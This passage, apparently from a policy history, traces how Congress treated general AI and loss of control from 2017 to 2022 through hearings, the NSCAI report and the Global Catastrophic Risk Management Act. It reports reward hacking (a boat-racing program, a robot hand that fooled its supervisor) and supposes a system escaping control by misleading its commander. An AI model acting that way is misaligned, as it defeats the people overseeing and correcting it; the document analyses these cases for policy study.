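Weber then asked how anyone could train workers if the technology was moving that fast. Brockman replied, "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline", because too many people and organisations were involved. If that was true, Congress could only prepare. But Brockman had also urged policymakers in writing to lay the foundations for international cooperation so that countries would not race to build AGI, which suggests that policy could affect the timeline. No member asked him to reconcile the two positions.

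With his time up, Weber asked for a yes or no answer on whether losing its dominance in AI would put the United States "in a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness." Persons, Brockman and Li all said yes. The one-word format left no room for the warning in Brockman's written testimony that the more adversarial the climate in which people create AGI, the less likely a good outcome becomes.

Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who had also spoken at the 2003 nanotechnology hearing, asked whether machines would take over tedious, low-skilled work or outperform people in high-level jobs. AGI as Brockman defined it would do both. Li answered instead of Brockman, using nursing as an example. She found it very hard to imagine AI replacing the whole profession, but said it could take over tasks such as typing up patients' charts. When Rohrabacher asked if they were talking about robots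 or "a box that thinks", she described voice assistants and small delivery robots, which are both narrow AI.

Other members asked which countries led the field, how to protect the electric grid and how to support universities. When Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, asked about cybercrime, Brockman brought up AGI again. He said that an AGI would be as deeply integrated into people's lives as the internet and would act on their behalf, so hacking it or giving it the wrong values could cause disruption on a very large scale. Palmer then asked about a military space corps.

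Foster, who spoke last, took the computing figures more seriously than anyone else. He had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, and had worked through part of a tutorial on a modern version during a government shutdown. He said the algorithms had not changed much, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He concluded that there would be a huge leap forward even if nobody had any brilliant new ideas. This was most of Brockman's argument. Foster applied it to the future of work and used it to urge Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment.

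IPWatchdog (2018), a trade publication on patents, reported that the discussion centred on how AI might affect the workforce and society. It mentioned general AI as one of the planned topics in the hearing's charter.

### The written questions

In questions for the record, Comstock asked three of the witnesses what research would do most to advance AGI and who should carry it out. She also asked Persons and Brockman how individuals or countries might use AGI in an attack, and whether it could do more damage than the recent theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. She never asked a witness whether people might lose control of AGI, although she had raised that possibility in her opening statement.

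Persons replied that GAO had not done work on either subject. Brockman wrote that progress toward AGI would need the intellectual environment of a university, the resources of industry and the flexibility of a start-up, and that OpenAI had deliberately tried to balance the three. He expected advanced AI to make attacks easier to carry out and harder to trace.

Li objected to the term in her answer, writing, "I caution against the notion of 'AGI' as the focus of this endeavor." She wrote that researchers did not agree on whether the distinction between AGI and AI was necessary or even made sense, and that AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and health care. She was right that people used the term loosely, as the table of definitions above shows. But AGI could still be important even if nobody can say exactly which systems would qualify.

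Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who had not spoken at the hearing, sent questions to all four witnesses. He asked how confidently anyone could guarantee that they would prevent psychopathic AIs, "such as MIT's Norman". Norman was a program that described new images in frightening terms after researchers trained it on frightening images. Carbonell called it a publicity stunt. Brockman thought it showed how much an AI system depends on its training data, and warned against treating it as evidence that such traits might emerge on their own.

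Dunn also asked, "Will we create an algorithm that will override data input?" It is unclear what he meant, but Carbonell took him to be asking about rules that a machine would always obey, whatever it learned later. He answered that this was possible but required extra machinery. He explained that such rules were hard to build in because an ordinary neural network will forget earlier information if it receives an overwhelming amount of new data. This explanation made his answer more candid than the one IBM gave Gary Peters in 2017.

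Brockman answered the same question by describing a program that OpenAI had trained to get the highest score in a boat-racing game, assuming it would try to finish the race quickly. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. Brockman explained that the program had found an unexpected way to do what its designers asked, rather than ignoring its data. The designers, he said, had failed to put "the spirit of the game" into the instructions.

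This example explains the danger of a badly specified goal far better than anything the witnesses said aloud. The program had a score to maximise and none of what Sherman called ambition. It shows how a machine can go wrong without malice or consciousness, and Comstock could have used it in June to make her question sound much less farfetched. It does not show that people would lose control of a more capable system, because a boat in a video game is harmless and its designers could stop it at any time.

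### OpenAI's request for measurement

Brockman mainly recommended that the government measure progress in AI so that it could forecast which abilities would arrive and when. He had asked the Senate for much the same thing in 2016. In writing, he presented measurement as an alternative to both panic and a lack of caution. He also thought it was the most practical way to begin international cooperation, because each country's measurement teams would want to compare methods.

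Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, was the only member to follow this up. He asked whether the government needed a new agency for AI and how progress could be measured. Brockman did not think a new agency was necessary. He suggested that existing ones could hold public competitions on problems they wanted to solve and set up standard environments for testing robots. He named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), GAO and the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley. Such contests would show what AI could do at a given moment, but forecasting AGI would also require somebody to collect the results over many years and identify the trend.

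Congress had a convenient opportunity to require NIST to track how fast AI was developing, because Comstock was introducing a bill on NIST that same day and the committee planned to mark it up the next day. But as she and Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, described it, the bill directed NIST to support the development of AI. No one at the hearing suggested adding a tracking requirement.

Exactly a year later, on June 26, 2019, OpenAI repeated its request. Jack Clark, its policy director, told the full committee that the government should invest in its own measurement and testing of AI, perhaps at NIST. According to the transcript, his reasons differed from those OpenAI gave in 2018. Clark wanted regular tests for problems such as bias, so that the public would know what AI systems did well, what they did badly and "who they're failing". He repeated the figure of 300,000, but as a sign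 of how much industry was investing. He did not mention AGI in his spoken testimony.

By then the White House had directed NIST to plan technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who had become the committee's senior Republican, wrote that NIST would also expand its research on measurement to encourage businesses to adopt the technology. This work would help buyers judge whether a product was reliable, but Brockman had wanted Congress to know how soon far more capable systems might appear. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 came closer to that by instructing advisers to address progress toward AGI.

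Some of the measuring went ahead without Congress. OpenAI was helping to develop Stanford's AI Index, and Clark helped to run it.

### The hearing of June 2019

The committee's 2019 hearing was about the societal and ethical implications of AI, not general AI. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, had become chairwoman after her party won the House. She said in her opening statement that AI was no longer a futuristic idea, "at least not artificial intelligence designed for a specific task", and then talked about hiring, advertising and policing. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, described advances in narrow AI. Lucas mentioned AGI in his written statement only to recall that the committee had held a hearing on it in the previous Congress.

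*House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* (Anderson, 2019) emphasises Johnson's call to consider ethics at every stage of research and development. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by COSSA, an association of social scientists, lists bias, the changing nature of work, the economy and health care as the subjects members and witnesses discussed.

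Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified that an Amazon product she had tested made no errors on white men but had an error rate of 31 per cent on women of colour. Such evidence about products already on sale was a good reason to hold such a hearing, because a committee could act on it much more easily than on a disagreement about what computers might do in five or 50 years.

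The committee had also lost most of the members who had shown an interest in AGI. Lipinski remained, but Comstock had lost her seat in the 2018 election, and Veasey, Esty and Dunn were no longer on the committee.

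## Control of machines in defence hearings and the national security commission, 2017 to 2022

On July 18, 2017, General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the US military, warned senators against unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control". He was answering Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who five months later sent IBM a written question about systems that keep learning after their release. Peters had asked only whether a person must approve before a machine kills someone, although Selva's remark sounds like a reply to Ted Cruz's broader question about Skynet. The national security commission that Congress created in 2018 also mostly treated control as a question of human approval.

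### The exchange between Peters and Selva

The hearing was about Selva's reappointment as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Peters first asked how far the armed services had got with autonomy and robotics, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's published transcript. Selva avoided specifics because they might expose weaknesses in opponents' defences that the Pentagon hoped to exploit. But he called AI's potential to make command faster and more accurate "very compelling".

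Peters then turned to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which he said was due to expire that year. He said it barred any machine from taking lethal action "without a human operator in the decision-making loop". WTVR (2017), a Virginia television station, described the rule similarly. The 2012 directive is less strict than either description. It requires weapons to leave their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

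Peters worried that adversaries often ignored the moral questions behind the policy. He cited an article in Defense One, a trade publication, about Russian plans for weapons that use a neural network to identify and engage targets, and asked Selva about the renewal and the Russians. Common Dreams (2017), a progressive news site, took him to be suggesting that the rule could leave the United States behind. Peters did not quite say that, but his question invited Selva to weigh the rule against that risk.

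Selva expected a "raucous debate" inside the Pentagon about whether to take people out of the decision to kill, and said he wanted to keep them in it. His main reason was legal and moral. The laws of war require attacks to be proportionate and to discriminate between targets, and he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking a human life. He still wanted the military to study such weapons to find and exploit their vulnerabilities. He then warned about robots that nobody knows how to control, a problem he said was "way off in the future" but needed attention "right now".

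Peters thanked him, and the next senator asked about nuclear policy.

### Two meanings of control

In debates about weapons, control usually means that a person approves the use of force. At a Brookings (2018) event on autonomous weapons, this was called "meaningful human control", and its purpose was to comply with the laws of war, which require armies to spare civilians where they can. Some scientists and campaigners wanted a treaty banning weapons that lacked such control.

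Even a weapon with little intelligence can lack this kind of control. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that more than thirty countries had defensive systems, such as the Patriot missile, that could fire automatically under human supervision. Israel's Harpy drone was more autonomous. Once launched, it could circle an area, search for enemy radars and attack them without human approval. Five other countries had bought it, including China.

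The other meaning of control is whether people can keep authority over systems more capable than themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) connects the danger of losing that authority to systems that pursue misaligned objectives, goals that differ from what people intended.

A system can lack one kind of control and not the other. The Harpy attacks without human approval, but nobody expects it to resist its owners. A much more capable system might request approval for every strike and still escape control, for instance by giving its commander false information about the strike's effects. Human approval is a protection only if the person can check the request and the machine does not act when approval is refused.

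Peters meant approval of the use of force, since he asked about a rule on lethal action and about Russian targeting. Selva's answer was mostly about that too, but his last warning went further. Weapons such as the Harpy could already choose their own targets, so whatever he thought was far in the future was presumably more capable. He may also have been exaggerating to make a point about ethics, and Peters did not ask him to clarify.

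Selva offered the ethical rules of war as the protection against uncontrollable robots, but such rules can only restrain machines that already obey people. The best argument for his view is that the rules could help indirectly, because a military that requires a person to take part in every decision to kill has less reason to build machines that can operate without one.

Some reporters made the remark sound more like science fiction than it was. Common Dreams connected it to Elon Musk's warning about AI surpassing people, which he had given to state governors three days earlier. IBTimes UK's *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general* added sentience, which Selva had not mentioned in the exchange. According to the Pentagon's own account, Garamone's (2017) *Selva Addresses Global Challenges, Readiness in Capitol Hill Hearing*, world threats and the readiness of US forces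 dominated the questions, and the transcript confirms this.

The Senate confirmed Selva by voice vote on July 31, "without drama" (Mehta 2017). The Pentagon kept the directive in force until January 2023, when it issued an updated version that still calls for human judgment.

### The pressure for speed

Other senators at the hearing asked Selva about AI because they wanted the Pentagon to use more of it. Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked about the Third Offset, the Pentagon's plan to regain a technological advantage over its rivals. Selva said that people and machines working together would understand a battle and react to it faster than an opponent could respond. He called machine-to-machine defence of computer networks "an absolute requirement", because a defence that ran at human speed would lose.

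Selva accepted that machines would act by themselves in cyberspace but wanted a person to decide on killing. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain when defenders have seconds to respond to a volley of missiles. Systems like the Patriot have automatic modes for that situation.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the Pentagon did not seem to be moving very fast on new technology. Selva recommended building and testing prototypes quickly, and mentioned work with Silicon Valley companies on software that recognises targets automatically. Cruz, who had asked four AI experts about Skynet eight months earlier, also questioned Selva that morning, about Iran's nuclear programme and a proposed military branch for space.

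Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, had described the dilemma in May 2016. Slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association quote him asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". He worried that requiring human approval might slow the United States enough to lose a war, rather than that the machines would turn on everyone, which is the usual fear about Terminators. The slides also quote Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, on the "fundamental disadvantage" of being more constrained than others.

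### The national security commission

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in the same defence act that required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI. Brad Sherman had asked for a national commission on engineered intelligence in 2000, to work out the ethics of a new intelligent species before anyone built one. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, its task was instead to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Its mandate also listed the risks of military use, ethical concerns and the future evolution of AI, so the commissioners were free to consider general AI.

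Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners, as HSToday noted. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Work was vice chair. Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, three of the four witnesses from Cruz's 2016 hearing, were also members. The commission included people who had told the Senate that it was time to start thinking about the dangers of general AI.

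The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* (March 2021) mainly urges the government to adopt AI faster and spend more on it, including by raising non-defence research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026. It warns that human operators will not be able to keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without AI of their own.

The commissioners thought autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if properly designed and tested, and if a "human commander or operator" authorised their use. This authorisation requirement is weaker than the rule Peters had described, because a commander who launches a Harpy has authorised its use even though nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

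The commission was stricter about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise their use, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. This was its most useful proposal for either kind of control because it would limit the damage a malfunctioning or disobedient system could do, though a system could still mislead the people making the decision. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

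The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor, at that time, in the country's interests. They proposed international standards for developing, testing and using such weapons, and talks with competitors about AI's effect on crises.

The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force had gone further in September 2020, proposing that the United States lead the writing of a global AI treaty along the lines of the Geneva Conventions. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the task force. The Geneva Conventions suit the military meaning of control, since they regulate how people treat each other in war. A treaty to keep people in charge of superhuman AI would probably have to restrict what governments and companies build in peacetime. The task force also proposed the Manhattan Project, the wartime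 programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for winning the AI race. It seems hard for a country to pursue both the treaty and the race, although the United States built the bomb before negotiating about it.

The commission's work on safety was about reliability. In the "justified confidence" section of its executive summary, the commission argues that leaders will not adopt unpredictable AI systems, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. It recommends research on making systems robust, and better testing as they grow more complex. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, highlighted a related proposal for independent centres to test national security systems that could affect people in the United States.

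These proposals would have provided some of the testing that OpenAI had been requesting since 2016, but not the forecasts of general AI that Greg Brockman had wanted.

### General AI in the commission's report

The commission discussed general AI in a background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, which comes before the 16 chapters of recommendations. A passage there, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", begins by contrasting the narrow abilities of existing systems with human abilities. The executive summary does not mention AGI.

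A January 2021 draft of the report contains a full version of the passage. NSCAI explained that people learn without explicit instruction, apply skills from one task to another, and rely heavily on common sense. It described AGI as some researchers' phrase for the goal of extending AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This definition is loose, much like Barbara Comstock's in 2018.

The draft summarised a disagreement about how general AI might arrive. Some people expected specific breakthroughs to produce human-like abilities, while others expected AI to become more general one skill at a time. Gradual progress would give Congress more warning, but the draft did not discuss this.

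The draft stated that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but gave no source. A passage two pages earlier gave readers reason to doubt this estimate. It called the future of AI difficult to forecast and noted that five years before, few people would have predicted programs that write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. The paper cited for that was about GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

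The draft also gave little evidence about who was building general AI. It referred only to "some efforts" to pursue it, and a footnote cited two online lists of companies, one titled *9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI*. The commission could have asked developers about their plans and expectations, since it had access to almost anyone in the field and several of its members ran AI research laboratories or technology companies.

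The draft predicted that general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, and the passage ended by advising that the United States "should not shy away" from studying it and working to achieve it. It did not also advise working on how to keep such systems under control. The omission is harder to defend because the commission did not think the whole subject could wait. If the country should start on a goal that is decades away, it could also start on the safety problems that come with it, which Horvitz and Moore had described in their written testimony to Cruz.

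The National AI Initiative Act, which became law that month, on January 1, told a new group of advisers to report on progress toward AGI. This suggested that progress was worth tracking, although the commission's draft implied that there would be little of it for a long time.

Commissioners later testified to Congress again. Schmidt appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021, at a hearing on emerging technologies. In May 2022 Horvitz and Moore testified to the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee about the use of AI in cyberspace. General AI was not the announced subject of either hearing, so finding any mention of it by a member would require checking the transcripts. Also in 2022, Peters was a sponsor of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

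### Later advice on general AI

The commission's mandate ended in 2021, but its staff worked so well together that they decided to continue, according to AI Today (2025). They formed a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The commission had put breakthroughs decades away, but four years later, in a memo of January 2025, SCSP (2025) expected the "next level of AGI" that same year.

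The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, went further. Axios (2025) reported that the commission wanted lawmakers to set up a project like the Manhattan Project to achieve AGI first. The House task force had made the same comparison in 2020, but for AI as a whole.

According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young asked committees in 2024 to establish how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be. When Rounds and Heinrich questioned Selva in 2017, within a few minutes of Peters, Rounds asked about protecting commercial airlines from cyberattacks and Heinrich asked about lasers and microwave weapons.

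## The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

In December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law as part of Congress's annual defence bill. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilization, including the risk of human extinction, and to plan for keeping Americans alive after a disaster. The Act does not mention AI, but the first assessment covered it and found "no compelling evidence" that it could take power from humanity within 30 years.

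### From bill to law

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, who had asked a general about autonomous weapons in July 2017, introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 4488 on June 23, 2022. Peters chaired the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which would consider the bill, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. A House version followed on July 28, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, from the American Institute of Physics.

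The Senate committee approved an amended text by voice vote on August 3. The full Senate never voted on it separately, and LegiScan's *US SB4488* lists the bill as having died in the chamber. Congress instead included a revised version as sections 7302 to 7309 of the defence authorisation act, Public Law 117-263, which became law on December 23.

The bill changed a good deal before it became law. The table compares the text as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), with the law as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*.

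| | Bill, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency |
| Estimates of total risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | No |
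| Report on whether the government itself could keep working | Yes | No |
| Deadline for a strategy to help survivors | One year | None |
| Mention of AI | No | No |

Most of these changes weakened the bill. The interagency committee would have included the Director of National Intelligence, but the law does not list the Director among the officials to consult. Under a closing provision in the U.S. Code, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports.

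The act sets no deadline for completing the survival strategy, and two later deadlines depend on it. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of its completion, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If the department never finished the strategy, neither the exercise nor the report would come due.

### What the Act covers

The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than the usual academic definition, which also includes disasters that leave people alive but permanently ruin their prospects. One possibility Brad Sherman described to the House in 2003 was that machines would take over and keep people as pets. Under the Act, that would be a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events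 serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

Five of the Act's six examples of threats are specific: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. The sixth, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", is the only one that could include AI. Its wording fits loss of control fairly well, because "accidental" covers a disaster that nobody intended and "development" covers one that happens before a product is on sale. But the Act leaves the department to decide which technologies count, whereas the 2003 nanotechnology law named AI "which exceeds human capacity".

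The Act first requires a report to four congressional committees within a year and then every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separating the likelihood of a catastrophe from its consequences. It must do the same for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and list even very unlikely threats. These instructions would have improved most of the earlier hearings, where witnesses gave dates for general AI but hardly ever a probability.

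The department's second duty is to add the strategy for survivors to each of the government's disaster plans. The strategy has to explain how people would get food, water, shelter and other necessities. Planners must assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much.

Such a plan would be useful after an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid, since people without electricity need the same help whatever caused the failure. It would be much less useful against an AI system that nobody could switch off, and of no use if humans went extinct.

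### What the sponsors said about AI

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions AI in one sentence, which describes a potential risk of technologies such as AI "being abused in a way that pose catastrophic risk". The word "abused" implies that someone misuses the technology, so the sentence covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus but not a machine that escapes its makers' control.

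The committee's press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* also listed a risk from AI among those the bill would help counter. Another release gave "AI systems gone awry" as an example of an unlikely catastrophe, a phrase that sounds more like an accident or a loss of control. Peters described the threats only in general terms in the committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, calling them perhaps unlikely but "hard to foresee".

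The sponsors had AI in mind, though they don't seem to have distinguished the misuse of AI from its failure. The law's phrase "intentional or accidental" makes that distinction better than the committee's explanation does.

Portman had a longer record on AI than most senators. In 2019 he and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, founded the Senate's AI caucus. In 2021 they wrote to Sethuraman Panchanathan, director of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF funds much of the country's basic research and had begun setting up national AI institutes in 2020.

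The letter, included in *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics* (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich), asked NSF to make safety and ethics two new research themes, ideally with their own institutes. NSF already included both in its other AI research, but the senators wanted scientists to pursue them "for their own ends", because otherwise they might remain only good practices in research on other topics.

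Portman and Heinrich defined AI safety as technical work to make AI systems less dangerous, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is a fair summary of the problem with badly specified goals, and it applies to a superhuman system as much as to a chatbot. They did not mention AGI, and the harms they listed were more ordinary, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and deliberate attacks on AI systems.

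It is unclear whether NSF replied. It later announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF described the aim as systems that are "both safe and resilient", which is close to what the senators had wanted, but there is no evidence that their letter led to the funding.

Portman left the Senate in January 2023. That December, he told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023) that AI was a general-purpose technology like steam power, and that a single regulator for it would be a mistake. He preferred to deal with harms "on a use case by use case basis". This approach works for medical software or military logistics, but a general AI would have no fixed list of uses. He was open to new structures to manage "novel risks from the most advanced AI systems" if their supporters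 first showed why existing powers were not enough.

The statement lists several AI measures Portman had worked on, including a law with Peters to train government buyers. It does not include the 2022 Act, so he may not have thought of it as an AI law.

### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre run for the government by RAND, a nonprofit policy institute. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline.

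*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology. It covered synthetic biology under pandemics and gave AI its own chapter as one of six main subjects. Its findings do not necessarily represent the department's views.

Their main conclusion is that AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". An asteroid or a nuclear bomb destroys things directly, but AI needs something else to act through. It might give a malicious person the knowledge to design a weapon, or it might get into an important system and pursue goals people didn't intend.

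Nuclear war was their clearest example. They thought it least likely that a badly designed AI system would set off a weapon by itself, and much more likely that AI would contribute to a human mistake. For instance, a faulty system might falsely warn of an enemy attack, leading a commander to order retaliation. The national security commission proposed that only people be allowed to authorise a nuclear strike, but this rule would not prevent such a mistake.

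The chapter also explains how a machine can go wrong without anyone attacking it. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human watching through a camera and rewarding success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The boat-racing program that Greg Brockman described to the House in 2018 had also found an unintended way to score well. The robot hand is more worrying because its method worked by fooling the person supervising it.

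Willis and colleagues were far more sceptical about an AI takeover. They described the argument fairly, but considered its likelihood over 100 years unknowable. They found no compelling evidence that it could happen in the next 30 years, and called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

This judgement has little support. A footnote cites one work on AI consciousness and another on whether the sudden new abilities of large language models are a "mirage". A machine does not need to be conscious to resist control. If new abilities appear gradually, progress may be easier to predict, but that does not show where it will stop. The chapter also calls existing AI narrow, with output relevant to "a single cognitive domain", although it has just described language models as general-purpose systems that can perform many tasks nobody trained them to do.

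However, the chapter cites a 2022 survey in which 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. It also cites a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which is within the Act's 30 years.

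These estimates may be little better than guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to work from, but the Act requires expert estimates. The researchers treated the surveys as evidence of opinion in the field and gave no probability of their own because they considered the risk "deeply uncertain". This was defensible, and the Act allows it for individual threats. But a hurried reader could easily take "no compelling evidence" to mean that the risk is low, when the chapter reports that there is very little evidence either way.

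Willis and colleagues were also unsure how the risk from AI would change over the next ten years. They marked it as increasing in one table, but warned in the text next to it that the uncertainties were too large to judge the change with any confidence.

The government's assessment deals almost entirely with prevention in its advice on AI. It lists safer development, a pause until safety rules exist, human oversight in high-risk uses, and keeping the ability to modify AI systems or undo their deployment. The last two are sensible while people are still in control, but people would lose both in a takeover. The assessment's table of options for each threat has a blank entry for reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe, and it marks response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody could say what form the disaster would take. The Act's planning duties are about response and recovery, so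 by this assessment they have little to do with AI.

### What the government has done since

There seems to be no public record that the department has completed the survival strategy or that FEMA has tested it. This is weak evidence that they have done nothing, since the government does not release the results of its national exercises, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The exercise Legis1 describes simulates a major cyberattack, which AI could make more likely, but the exercise is not obviously connected with the Act.

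The planning duty was still law in September 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* shows. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* reports that the Trump administration and some members of Congress were considering how to reform FEMA, and in May 2026 the agency was inviting comments on a review council's recommendations (FEMA 2026). FEMA was unlikely to make planning for the collapse of civilization its top priority while its own reform was under discussion.

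Researchers outside government have continued the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, also treats AI as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would do most to prevent an AI catastrophe. The study included loss of human control among the harms, although less than a year and a half earlier the researchers' RAND colleagues had called an AI takeover a thought exercise.

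### Whether leaving out AI mattered

The Act may have passed because it did not single out AI. Senators could support preparing for pandemics and asteroids without having any opinion about superhuman AI or risking the kind of mockery Ted Cruz received for mentioning Skynet.

The 2003 nanotechnology law and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 both passed even though they named the subject. S. 4488 never mentioned AI, but it still failed as a separate bill. Its contents became law through the defence bill, as Portman noted many of the AI caucus's proposals had. It also helped that the sponsors led the relevant committee and that the final text gave opponents little to object to, since it imposed nothing on companies and created no new regulator.

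A later bill shows that going further is harder. Mitt Romney of Utah and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who were both at the 2022 markup, joined three other senators to propose an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, the proposal was meant to keep the most advanced models from posing unchecked chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks. There is no sign that it became law. The bill named AI, but it would also have created an office to oversee the technology, a far bigger step than ordering a report, so its failure would not show that naming AI was the obstacle.

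Adding "artificial intelligence" to the Act's list of examples would probably not have made the Act do much more about AI. RAND gave AI a full chapter even without the term, and the same plans for food and shelter would probably have followed, because the Act gives nobody the power to test an AI system or to stop anyone from building one.

The timetable might have been different if the Act had named AI. Ten years is a reasonable interval between assessments of supervolcanoes, which change very slowly, but Bill Foster had considered even one year a long time in AI. The next assessment under the Act is not due until December 2033.

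## Why so little followed

Before 2023, members of Congress got mentions of superhuman or general AI into two federal laws, the nanotechnology act of 2003 and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. A third, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, covered it without naming it. All three required studies or advice, but none let officials test an AI system or stop anyone from building one.

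Little followed partly because experts said that general AI was decades away, other subjects seemed more pressing, and nobody in Congress had the job of tracking it. But the cases differ most clearly in whether the member asked for action. Members who only asked questions got answers, while those who wrote a modest request into a bill that was likely to pass got it into law.

### The cases compared

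| Member | Year | Form | Request | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Sherman | 2000 | Floor speeches | A national commission | None | No commission |
| Brad Sherman | 2003 | Hearing and amendments | Ethics research on non-human intelligence; 5 per cent of funds for all social research | Forecasts of 25 to 45 years, and one "I hope never" | Clause in law, but no fixed share |
| Ted Cruz | 2016 | Hearing | None | No imminent threat, but time to start thinking | None |
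| Gary Peters | July 2017 | Hearing | None (he asked about a Pentagon rule) | A general wanted people to keep the decision to kill | The Pentagon kept its rule |
| Maria Cantwell, John Delaney and others | December 2017 | Bill | An advisory committee on narrow and general AI | No vote | Bill died; a 2020 law created a similar committee |
| Ted Cruz | December 2017 | Hearing | None | General AI is far off and existing policies are enough | None |
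| Gary Peters | December 2017 | Written question | None (he asked about IBM's safeguards) | A list of safeguards | None |
| Barbara Comstock and Daniel Lipinski | 2018 | Hearing | None | GAO: decades away, if ever. OpenAI: perhaps within five years | None |
| Gary Peters and Rob Portman | 2022 | Bill | An assessment of catastrophic risks and a plan for survivors | RAND: "no compelling evidence" of an AI takeover within 30 years | Law; assessment in 2024 |

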